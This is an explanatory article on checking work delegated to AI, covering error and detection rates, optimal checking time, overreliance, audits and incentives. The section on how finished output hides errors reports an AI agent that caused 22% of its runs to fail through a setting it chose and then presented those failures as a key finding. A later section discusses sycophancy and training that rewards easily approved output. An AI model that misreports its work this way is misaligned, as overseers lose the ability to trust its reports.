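# Checking delegated AI work with little effort, and correcting it when it is wrong

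## What it means to delegate work to AI and check the result

Delegating work to AI means having an AI system do a task while a person stays responsible for the result. The system returns an output, such as a draft, a recommendation or a completed action, and the person decides whether to accept it. Redoing the whole task would show whether the output is right but would use up the time that delegation saves. So people mostly rely on a light check that takes much less effort than the task, such as opening a cited source, asking a colleague or running the draft past a second AI model. A light check is enough when few errors get past it and those few do little harm, but the person can't tell from the output alone whether either condition holds.

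The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) on 240 real freelance projects and counts how many results meet the standard of a paid professional, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Remote Labor Index*. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and on 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In a newer test, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

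### One brief, from request to record

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who ask the same model to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. The job takes 90 minutes without AI. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes after 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes after 6 minutes. In Lijo's experiment based on this task, the brief gives each company's revenue, net income and operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) for one quarter, which makes nine figures in total. The filings are the companies' quarterly reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

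The analyst first has to decide whether to delegate at all, which depends partly on whether instructing the model, checking its work and repairing it will together take less than ninety minutes. The brief is also a good candidate for delegation because each figure has one correct value, which the analyst can read off a filing or work out with a single division, so a checker can settle any doubt. Career advice and ethical judgements lack such a benchmark, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that undue deference to an AI is harder to detect in such cases.

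Some errors start in the instructions. An analyst who asks for "the latest revenue" from a second-quarter report could mean revenue for the quarter or for the year to date. The report gives both figures, so the AI may pick the wrong one.

The work an AI returns looks finished whether or not it is right. Lijo planted five kinds of wrong figure in his test briefs: a number from an earlier period, a year-to-date total in place of the quarter, another company's number, a number with its digits in the wrong order, and a margin with the wrong numerator. A reader can notice another company's number from the brief alone, because it appears there twice. The other four kinds can look correct until someone opens the filing. The 34-minute analyst has checked the draft, while the six-minute analyst has only read it.

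The same gap appears in other kinds of work. One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator. The actual 3D model was untextured and malformed, and the Center for AI Safety notes that a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a subtler case. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and someone who read only the write-up could have mistaken this for a real result.

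After the check, the analyst accepts the output or repairs it by correcting the figures, asking the model again or redoing the brief. Two more steps are easy to skip because the brief is now right. The analyst can record which figure was wrong, what kind of error it was and what exposed it. Before the next brief, the analyst can also change the instructions, the way of checking or the decision to delegate this kind of work.

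### Error rate, detection rate and escaped errors

The error rate, *q*, is the share of AI outputs of a given kind that contain an error that matters. For Lijo, an error matters if the task's owner would send the work back because of it. Examples are a wrong figure, a failing software test and an invented citation.

AI error rates vary so much between kinds of work that a single overall rate would not help anyone decide how closely to check a particular brief. In Lijo's experiment a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, while much stronger models still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Hong and colleagues found a similar spread within one organisation, Epoch. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on Epoch's tasks, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. But the group had already dropped a basic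 charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per figure or per brief. Suppose each of the nine figures in a brief has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all nine are right is 0.98⁹, or about 83%, so about 17% of briefs contain at least one wrong figure.

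The detection rate, *d*, is the share of flawed outputs that a given check catches. An escaped error is one that passes the check and reaches whoever uses the result. If repairs work, then

share of outputs with an escaped error = *q* × (1 − *d*).

If 20 briefs in 100 contain an error (*q* = 20%) and the check catches 15 of those (*d* = 75%), five flawed briefs reach their readers. The detection rate depends on both the check and the kind of error. When Lijo had an AI reviewer look for the planted figures, with one to nine lookups in the filings, it caught 89% of the numbers taken from another company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

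### Accepting and rejecting

A person deciding whether to accept an AI output can err through overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output, or underreliance, which is rejecting a correct one. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse. Ibrahim and colleagues use overreliance more broadly, to include delegating a task that one should have kept.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
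| **AI output is right** | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance: good work goes to waste |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance: the error escapes | Correct self-reliance: the person catches the error |

The table covers outcomes but not effort. The six-minute analyst relied correctly on the AI for seven figures and overrelied on it for two, without checking any of them, but the brief judged as a whole is a single case of overreliance. An analyst who remembers last month's errors and throws away a correct draft to spend ninety minutes on a new one is underrelying. Researchers call the reluctance behind that choice "algorithm aversion."

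Ibrahim and colleagues adopt a definition of overreliance based on what a person does, regardless of how the person feels about the machine. Trust makes overreliance more likely, but an analyst who distrusts a draft can still send it on because the meeting starts in ten minutes. Experts can overrely too. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had made up, even though lawyers know how to look up a case.

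Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, whether or not it is right, instead of looking for evidence against it. Anchoring is the tendency to agree with an answer more readily after seeing it before forming one's own. Both can spoil a check that looks careful. An analyst checking a quarter's revenue who has just read "revenue: $4.2 billion" in a draft may search the filing for 4.2, find it and tick the figure off, even though it is in the year-to-date column. Looking up the quarter's revenue first and then comparing it with the draft would expose the error with hardly any more work.

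### The human in the loop

Organisations often respond to worries about AI errors by promising a "human in the loop". The phrase covers any system in which people give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data as part of its operation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to several traditions that give the person different roles. In aviation, the person is meant to prevent harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person's responses are used for further training. Someone who uses an AI agent at work may now fill all of these roles while also trying to finish a task.

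The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which includes watching for anomalies, staying alert to automation bias, and being able to override or reverse what the system does. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it for each decision.

Both of Lijo's analysts were in the loop. Each received the draft and approved it, though they could have rejected it, and one of the desks sent out two wrong figures. This problem is often worse with agents than with a one-page brief. An agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can read them, and it may ask for permission so often that its user stops paying attention to the requests, which is known as approval fatigue.

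A log of the errors that reviewers found does not show how many they missed either. It gives only *q* × *d*, the share of all outputs that were flawed and caught. Suppose a reviewer finds errors in 5 briefs out of 100. The log would be the same if only 5 were flawed and the reviewer caught them all, or if 50 were flawed and the reviewer caught one in ten, leaving 45 flawed briefs in use. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check a random sample of the briefs thoroughly (an audit) or plant errors and see whether the reviewer finds them (seeded errors).

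### Where a correction can go

Once the analyst has found the two wrong figures, the finding can feed back into the work in three places.

The nearest place to make a correction is the brief itself. The analyst types in the right numbers, or tells the model which ones are wrong and asks for a new draft. A new draft needs a new check, since the model may change figures that were correct. This takes minutes and spares the reader of this brief the errors, but the error rate on the next brief will be the same if the model and instructions are the same.

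The second place to make a correction is the working process. Suppose the analyst's notes show that both wrong figures were year-to-date totals. The next request can then name the exact quarter, which should lower *q*, and ask for the column heading beside each figure, which should make this kind of error easier to spot and so raise *d*. Improving the process this way requires a written record, and a bad record can make the process worse. If the six-minute analyst keeps notes, they say "nine figures, no errors", and after ten briefs like that they seem to justify checking even less.

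The third loop runs through the model's training, and the developer closes it rather than the analyst. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by signals such as how frequently users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired people approve plans because they read well, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which weaken the next round of checking. This can happen without any developer intending it, wherever people's approval doesn't match whether the work is correct, as with the six-minute analyst.

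Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and they do not measure it in a deployed product. The closest evidence they cite is about sycophancy, the tendency of some models to agree with their users. People prefer and trust such models more than less agreeable ones, although the models endorse users' conduct more often than human evaluators do. This supports the first half of the argument, that people reward outputs for qualities other than being right. We don't yet know whether hurried approvals at work have already made any model harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues would let approvals count in training only if someone also audits them against an independent measure of how well people were overseeing the system.

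## Deciding whether to delegate and how long to check

Checking a draft always takes minutes up front. A missed error may take up more minutes later, often someone else's. Lijo adds the two amounts of time together and uses the total to work out how long a check should last. The analyst with the nine-figure brief can use the same sum to decide when to skip the check and when to write the brief by hand.

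### The best checking time

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and the analyst checks it for *V* minutes. Lijo treats the check as a search. If there is an error and the analyst hasn't found it yet, the chance of finding it in the next minute is always the same, and the search takes κ (kappa) minutes on average. The detection rate after *V* minutes is then

*d* = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ).

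Bernard Koopman worked out this curve for the US Navy in the 1940s. With κ = 5, a checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The gains shrink because each extra five minutes of checking finds 63% of the remaining errors, and fewer remain each time.

An error that the analyst finds costs *R* minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs *c* minutes to put right later, and *c* is larger than *R*. To keep the sum simple, Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that the analyst fixes *V* in advance instead of stopping at the first problem. The expected cost of the check and what follows from it, in minutes, is

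*V* + *q* × [*d* × *R* + (1 − *d*) × *c*].

Finding an error saves *c* − *R* minutes compared with letting it escape. After *V* minutes, further checking turns up an error at a rate of (*q*/κ) × e^(−*V*/κ) per minute, so each minute spent saves

*q*(*c* − *R*)/κ × e^(−*V*/κ) minutes.

The analyst should carry on while this is more than one and stop when it falls to one. Solving for *V* gives

best *V* = κ × ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

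If the error rate is below the threshold *q*† ("q-dagger"), checking saves less time than it takes, even at the start, so it is best not to check.

In Lijo's example κ is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to unwind. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, checking at first saves almost 12 minutes for each minute spent. That rate falls to 1.6 after ten minutes and to one after 12.3 minutes. An analyst who stops there catches about 92% of the errors. The expected time per brief is then 18.3 minutes, with 12.3 for checking, 0.9 for repairs and 5.1 for errors that still escape. If every draft went out unchecked, the expected time would be 60 minutes.

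*c* is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but a bad guess changes the answer fairly little because the best checking time depends on the logarithm of *c*. If an escaped error wastes five hours instead of ten, the best check takes 8.8 minutes instead of 12.3. The answer does change for a very different kind of task, such as an internal note where a wrong figure would waste half an hour of someone's time. The threshold then rises to 25%, so a draft with a 10% chance of error can go out unread.

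The decision to delegate follows from the same numbers. When a check is worth making, repairs and escaped errors together cost *qR* + κ minutes on average, so the delegated brief costs

instructions + waiting + best *V* + *qR* + κ.

If instructions and waiting take 6 minutes, the total for delegating in the example is about 24 minutes, compared with 90 minutes by hand plus the harm from the analyst's own mistakes. If instead half the drafts contain an error and finding one takes 40 minutes on average, the best check lasts 80 minutes and the total rises to 131 minutes. The analyst should then write the brief alone, unless the analyst's own mistakes would also do a lot of harm.

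### Why a better AI makes the work faster but not cleaner

The formula has an odd consequence, which shows up when only the error rate changes and the other numbers stay as they were.

| Error rate *q* | Best checking time | Errors caught | Briefs with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
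| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

The last column hardly changes because the analyst stops checking when the chance that an undiscovered error remains has fallen to *q*†, whatever the initial error rate. With a better AI, the analyst reaches that point sooner, but the briefs are about as reliable as before. A tenfold fall in the error rate saves κ × ln 10 minutes of checking, which is 11.5 minutes here. Readers benefit from further progress only when *q* drops below *q*†, because by then there is no checking left to cut.

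Making outputs easier to check can both shorten the check and let fewer errors through. Suppose the AI gives the page and column heading beside each figure, and this halves κ to 2.5 minutes. At a 10% error rate, the best check then takes 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and the share of briefs with an escaped error falls by half, to 0.42%. Just above the threshold, easier checking can lengthen the check, because a check that was barely worth making becomes worth doing thoroughly. Higher stakes also reduce escaped errors, but they make the check longer. If an escaped error means losing 100 hours, the best check takes 24 minutes and lets errors through in 0.08% of briefs.

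Lijo presents the constant escape rate as a prediction and has not tested it on people. The prediction also depends on the analyst knowing the error rate, and few people who use AI know it.

### What it costs to trust the AI too much

Suppose the analyst believes that 1% of drafts contain an error when the true figure is 10%. The formula then gives a checking time of 0.8 minutes, which saves the analyst about 12 minutes per brief, including time not spent on repairs. But errors now escape in 8.5% of briefs instead of 0.85%. The extra escapes add 46 minutes per brief on average, for a net loss of about 33 minutes.

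In general, someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m*, but still checks a little, loses

κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per task.

In the example, an analyst who overestimates the AI's reliability tenfold loses 33.5 minutes, while one who underestimates it tenfold loses 7, all to needless checking. Lijo therefore advises anyone unsure of the error rate to "be wrong in the paranoid direction." The advice matters less when the AI is nearly reliable enough to go unchecked. At a true error rate of 2%, an analyst who believes it is 0.2% skips the check altogether and loses only 2.5 minutes per brief.

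An office that times its staff but doesn't audit their finished work will miss this loss and rank the over-trusting analyst first.

### Where the formulas stop working

The exact results depend on the exponential detection curve. Lijo also tried a curve where an error becomes harder to find as the search goes on, as happens when some mistakes are obvious and the rest are well hidden. A second alternative made errors easier to find over time, as when a checker must first understand the draft. Under both curves, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate changes as the AI improves.

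The escape rate is also not constant if the analyst stops checking at the first error. Errors then escape in 0.60% of briefs when 30% of drafts are flawed and in 0.84% when only 2% are, so a better AI leads to slightly more escaped errors.

The result about over-trust is more robust. Lijo proves that under any detection curve, a person who underestimates the error rate checks for no longer than someone who knows the rate, and lets through at least as many errors. In Lijo's 12 comparisons with the alternative curves, the over-trusting person spent less time checking and let more errors through in 11, and did no better in the other.

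The model also doesn't fit a brief with nine figures, because the search has an end. If looking up each figure takes two minutes, the analyst has checked them all after 18 minutes and will have found any that are wrong. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the nine places, every look-up is worth the same, so the analyst should make all nine or none. The full check is worthwhile when *q* × (*c* − *R*) is more than 18 minutes, which with Lijo's values means an error rate above 3.1%. The exponential curve suits work with no such end, like a long legal memo, where another hour of reading might always turn up an error.

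The model also leaves out false alarms and drafts with several errors. It needs values for *c* and *q* but gives no way to measure *c*, and showing that an error rate is below 0.85% takes hundreds of thorough checks with no failures, as the next section explains.

### How review limits the time saved

If a person reviews every output, the job can't take less time than the review, however fast or accurate the AI is. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks drawn from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations. The 220 tasks analysed most closely took an expert 404 minutes on average, according to the experts' own estimates, which others in the same occupation checked. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, making it 90 times faster, but an expert took 109 minutes to assess an AI's output.

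Patwardhan and colleagues then consider an expert who asks for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

AI's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × time by hand,

where *w* is the share of drafts that pass. They count a draft as passing if graders preferred it to a human expert's work, which happened 39% of the time for GPT-5. The total comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Asking for new drafts until one passes raises this to 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts passed 12.5% of the time, the expert would have finished sooner without any AI.

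Lijo then drops the harsh assumption that every failed draft must be redone from scratch. In the best case, every draft passes or needs only a trivial fix, so the job takes 113.5 minutes and the speedup is 404/113.5, or about 3.6. This limit doesn't depend on how good GPT-5 was. Under the original assumption, a newer AI whose drafts pass 80% of the time would bring the speedup to about 2.1. An AI that answered perfectly and instantly would bring it to 3.7, and any larger speedup would require the expert to spend less time on review.

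Review time could fall, but how far is uncertain. The 109 minutes come from graders assessing work on a task for the first time, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect professionals to get quicker with practice. If a check took 20 minutes, the limit would rise from 3.6 to about 16.

Whether a shorter check is wise depends on what it would miss. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar." About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic," including about 3% that were "catastrophic," which covers things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, bad and catastrophic outputs together made up at most about 18% of its work. A 109-minute review of every output that caught all of them would save time only if each one took at least ten hours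 more to deal with later than at once. A wrong diagnosis can easily take more extra time than that, whereas a rambling memo usually won't. As Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, the published speedups don't account for catastrophic mistakes.

### The break-even cost of an error

An organisation that already uses AI can ask how cheap an escaped error would have to be for the time saved to be worth it. Lijo defines the break-even cost as

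minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task.

If the AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, the break-even point is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes per error. The AI is worth using if an escaped error does less harm than losing 600 minutes of work. This calculation requires only timings and an audit of finished work done with and without the AI, so it doesn't depend on a theory of how people check. If the AI makes the work faster and reduces errors, it is worth using however harmful an error is. If it makes the work slower but reduces errors, it is worth using only when an error does more harm than the break-even figure.

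Of the two analysts in the last section, the one who took six minutes saved 28 minutes over the careful one but let through two wrong figures. Skipping the check therefore saved time overall only if the wrong figures took less than 14 minutes each to sort out.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. About half worked on product ideas for a shoe company, and the AI made them faster and better at it. The other 373 had to tell a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the materials.

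| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | 49 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 min | 47 min |

The break-even figures are Lijo's. GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if catching and undoing a wrong recommendation took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. It is hard to believe that would be enough time for advice a chief executive might act on.

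The wrong answers were also hard to recognise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked graders who didn't know the right answer to score how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Incorrect recommendations written with AI scored about one and a half points higher on a ten-point scale than incorrect ones written without it. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have favoured the wrong answers written with AI.

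Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) blames over-reliance, saying that the consultants trusted the AI's analysis and followed it to the wrong conclusion. They certainly relied on the AI too much, but it's less clear that they overestimated its accuracy. Lijo points out that someone who knew the AI's error rate might also check very little if a wrong answer would do them little harm. The consultants did have something at stake, since the bottom 5% lost a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, but no client would act on what they wrote. Researchers could separate the two explanations with an experiment in which they told people the error rate or varied the stakes. This one can't, and it's weak evidence of how often today's AI would fail on such a case, because the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023.

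### When the worker's best choice harms the employer

Lijo's analyst counts all the time lost to an escaped error, including other people's, but real workers often don't. Suppose an escaped error takes up 600 minutes of the firm's time, but only 60 of the analyst's. The analyst's own threshold for checking is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At a 10% error rate, the analyst has no reason to check, and the firm loses an average of 60 minutes per brief, when the right check would have kept the total to 18.

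Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a whole model around this conflict. A worker succeeds at a task with probability *p*w when working alone, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*a. If the worker delegates and then detects an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The chance of success under delegation is therefore

*p*a + (1 − *p*a) × *d* × *p*w,

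where *d* is again the detection rate, which rises with the effort that the worker puts into checking. The worker gains from success, loses from failure and pays for all the effort. The employer usually has more to gain and lose, and bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort. In this model the worker's best choice is always one of three:

- to do the task by hand, if the worker is quick at it and poor at catching the AI's errors;
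- to delegate without checking, if the worker is slow at the task and poor at catching errors;
- to delegate and check, if the worker is good enough at catching errors.

Workers switch abruptly between these choices because every task they delegate brings the same expected gain or loss. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating all of them. A tiny change that turns a small expected loss into a small expected gain can therefore move a worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

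In an example with values from Huang and colleagues, chosen for illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the worker is bad at spotting AI errors, delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average but saves the effort of doing the task. If saving that effort is worth 1.3 units to the worker, the worker does the task by hand. If it is worth 1.5, the worker delegates everything and gains 0.1 units per task on average, while the employer, who counts 30% of the worker's effort, loses 2.15.

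A better AI can lower the success rate on a worker's tasks. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who delegates without checking loses only 0.7 units from the lower chance of success. The worker for whom doing the task by hand takes 1.3 units of effort now delegates too, and the success rate on that worker's tasks falls from 75% to 70%. If the worker wrongly believed that the AI had improved, they would also delegate, and the success rate would fall to 65%. In Lijo's model, a better AI never raises the escape rate of someone who knows how good it is. The results differ because Lijo's worker has already delegated and bears the full loss from errors, while this worker switches from doing the task by hand, which succeeds more often, and leaves most of the loss to the employer.

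Huang and colleagues relax many of their assumptions. If delegating gets more awkward the more a worker delegates, some workers delegate only part of the work and the jump becomes a gradual change, but employers still lose in some cases. A shortage of time makes the problem worse. When a worker is poor at checking and has too little time to do the task by hand, sending on the AI's output unchecked may be the best option left.

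To show how the model could use real data, they take one clinician from Collab-CXR, a dataset of X-ray diagnoses. They count a case as correct only if all 14 diagnoses match those of expert radiologists. The clinician alone was right in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's help in 39.5%. The estimated time per case fell from 172.5 to 116.8 with the AI's help, so the clinician seems to have become faster but less accurate, like the consultants.

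This example is weak evidence, and Huang and colleagues present it to illustrate how to fit their model, not to test it. It rests on 38 cases, and the clinician got 17 right alone and 15 with the AI. The recorded time with the AI was longer than without it, and fell to 116.8 only after they subtracted an estimate of the time spent entering information. They also excluded cases in which the AI was right and the clinician wrong, because their model doesn't cover them. When they applied their formulas to this clinician's numbers, the best choice was to work without the AI.

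### Paying people to check

Skipping the check can be sensible for a worker who knows that the AI is less accurate. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out the condition. A person who can either solve a problem or accept the AI's answer will accept it when

AI's chance of being right > person's chance − effort/(reward + penalty),

where the reward is for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. If effort costs 0.2 and the reward and penalty are 1 each, the person will follow an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate. The proposed remedy is a bonus for deciding independently. This suits cases where the AI gives advice on a decision that a person could make alone. For a ninety-minute brief, a bonus for working without the AI would throw away the time that delegation saves.

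An employer could instead reward checking directly. In the model by Huang and colleagues, even a small payment per unit of checking effort moves some workers from unchecked to checked delegation and shrinks the range of cases in which the employer loses. But the employer has to be able to see that effort. A log of which filings an analyst opened is imperfect evidence, because the analyst can open a filing without reading it. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit when a task succeeds has mixed effects in the same model, because the employer gives up that share even where the worker's behaviour hardly changes.

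Paying checkers for correct results works less and less well as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies how to pay people who check AI outputs. Suppose a careful check catches 90% of errors. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, careful checking raises the share of correct results from 90% to 99%. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the share rises only from 99% to 99.9%. A bonus for each correct result would then have to be ten times as large to motivate the same effort, and a checker who does nothing would still collect it 99% of the time.

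## Testing whether a kind of task can be checked lightly

An analyst who wants to spend less time checking each brief needs to know how often the AI gets such briefs wrong, and can estimate this by auditing a random sample. The sample should include only the kind of draft the analyst wants to check less, since a good record on quarterly filings may not carry over to annual reports, let alone legal memos.

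### How many clean audits it takes

Suppose the analyst audits *n* drafts and finds nothing wrong. If each draft has the same chance *q* of containing an error, independently of the others, a clean run of this length has a probability of (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 10%, thirty drafts would all turn out clean only 4% of the time, so thirty clean drafts are good evidence that the rate is lower. Statisticians usually rule out any rate at which the clean run had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

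upper limit on *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small. That turns the equation into *nq* ≈ ln 20, and ln 20 is almost exactly 3.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have done series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death still can't rule out a death rate of nearly 6%. Eypasch and colleagues apply the rule only to series of more than 30 operations, because 3/*n* overstates the upper limit for smaller series.

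| Clean audits | Highest error rate still plausible | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 352 | 0.85% | 0.85% |

The last row matches the example in the previous section, where skipping the check made sense only if the error rate was below 0.85%. Lijo calculates that the analyst would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. Lijo's experiment counts each look-up as three minutes, so auditing one draft with nine look-ups takes 27 minutes, and auditing all 352 takes about 158 hours.

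An AI accurate enough to go unchecked will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. Allowing for one error takes about 560 audits to establish the same limit on the error rate, and the analyst has to choose that number at the start. Planning for 352 audits and extending to 560 after finding an error gives the AI two chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

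The calculation also assumes that errors in different drafts are independent. The small model in Lijo's experiment produced 140 clean briefs, which would put its error rate below 2.1%, but the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings. If a confusing filing causes errors in every brief drawn from it, the 140 briefs provide little more evidence than 20 would, and 20 clean audits leave error rates of up to 14% plausible. The true limit is somewhere between 2.1% and 14%. Audits that miss errors also weaken the evidence. If they catch 80% of flawed drafts, the analyst needs 440 drafts to pass instead of 352.

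### Tasks that only look reliable

An office with many kinds of task may try the AI on ten drafts of each and stop checking the kinds that did well. Lijo shows that some kinds can do well by luck. Suppose the AI gets 80% of drafts right on every kind of task, and the office labels a kind reliable if at least nine of its ten drafts pass. The chance of nine passes is 26.8% and the chance of ten is 10.7%, so 37.6% of kinds earn the label by luck. Their average score on those ten drafts is 93%, so the office expects errors in 7% of later drafts of these kinds, when the true rate is 20%.

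The analyst can correct for this by choosing tasks with one set of drafts and measuring their reliability with another. In Lijo's simulation of 200 such tasks, the tasks that looked reliable on one half of their drafts scored 80% on the other half. An analyst who tries five prompts or five models and keeps the best needs the same precaution. Alternatively, the analyst can settle on one task and one setup before seeing any results, which avoids selecting a result that was good by luck.

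Ten drafts per task aren't even enough to show how many tasks the AI does reliably. Lijo gives an example in which reliability varies between tasks and the AI gets at least 90% of drafts right on 22.5% of them. Even with infinitely many tasks, ten results from each would be consistent with any share between 8% and 41%.

### From a demonstration to daily use

Organisations often decide on less evidence than ten drafts. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, compared what a tool has to do to impress a committee with what it has to do in a regulated financial firm. The study covered six kinds of work:

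- copying twelve set fields out of a fund document;
- screening names against a reference list;
- reconciling an account balance with a log of transactions;
- classifying clients under European investment rules;
- summarising a filing, with sources;
- comparing fees and withdrawal terms across four filings.

Ahuja ran each of them with four AI models in three setups. The first setup gave the model only the task. The second also asked it to cite a passage and state its confidence for each answer, and to decline to answer where the document didn't support an answer. The third added a second pass in which the model checked its own work. This made 72 configurations, and Ahuja ran each case three times.

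A configuration passed the demonstration if it got everything right in one run on one case. The production standard had four parts:

- **Accuracy:** at least 99% of the individual answers are right, over all cases and all runs.
- **Reproducibility:** the same input gives the same answer each time.
- **Groundedness:** at least 95% of the cited passages occur in the source document.
- **Detectability:** the confidence that the model states separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70.

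The detectability score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting half. A model that assigned its confidence at random would score 0.5.

Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration, and 32 of those also met the production standard. Of the 25 that didn't, 22 were not accurate enough, 15 reported uninformative confidence, 8 gave different answers on different runs, and 6 cited too many nonexistent passages. Many failed in more than one way. Three failed only because their answers varied between runs, which a single run could not have revealed.

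Accuracy varied widely by task. The models made no mistakes copying the fund fields in any setup, but average accuracy was 89% for classifying clients and 80% for reconciliation. Ahuja suggests that the AI struggles when a task requires doing arithmetic on the document or applying a rule to it. An office that moves from copying figures to calculating with them should therefore audit the new task separately.

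The reconciliation task shows how a demonstration can mislead. The model had to decide whether an opening balance and 15 to 24 transactions add up to the stated closing balance, and if not, give the size of the gap. Half the cases contained a gap. One open-weights model (a model that anyone can download) got 93% of answers right across all six kinds of work but only 32% on reconciliation. Its yes-or-no answers were about as accurate as guesses, and it gave the correct amount far less often. Because a guess is right half the time, a committee could easily have seen this model correctly report a gap in one demonstration and approved it for work that needs the amount.

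The standard reflects one practitioner's view of what regulated firms need. The groundedness test checks only that a cited passage exists, not that it supports the claim. The tests of the first four kinds of work used synthetic documents that were tidier than real ones, so Ahuja expects worse results in practice. On the real filings, no configuration met every part of the standard that applied to it.

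Ahuja also made a mistake that any auditor could make, writing an answer key that put a client above the legal size thresholds when its figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for the right answer, and another appeared perfect because its wrong answer matched the key. Ahuja's automatic checks all passed, and the error was found only because the result looked implausible. An auditor should recheck any surprising failure or surprisingly perfect score before drawing conclusions about the AI.

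### Reviewing the least confident answers first

An AI that isn't accurate enough to go unchecked may still be reliable on part of its work. If it states its confidence in each answer, a reviewer can check the answers below a threshold and accept the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction. The model abstains on inputs where it is unsure, and the share it answers is its coverage. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the accepted answers but gives the reviewer more to check.

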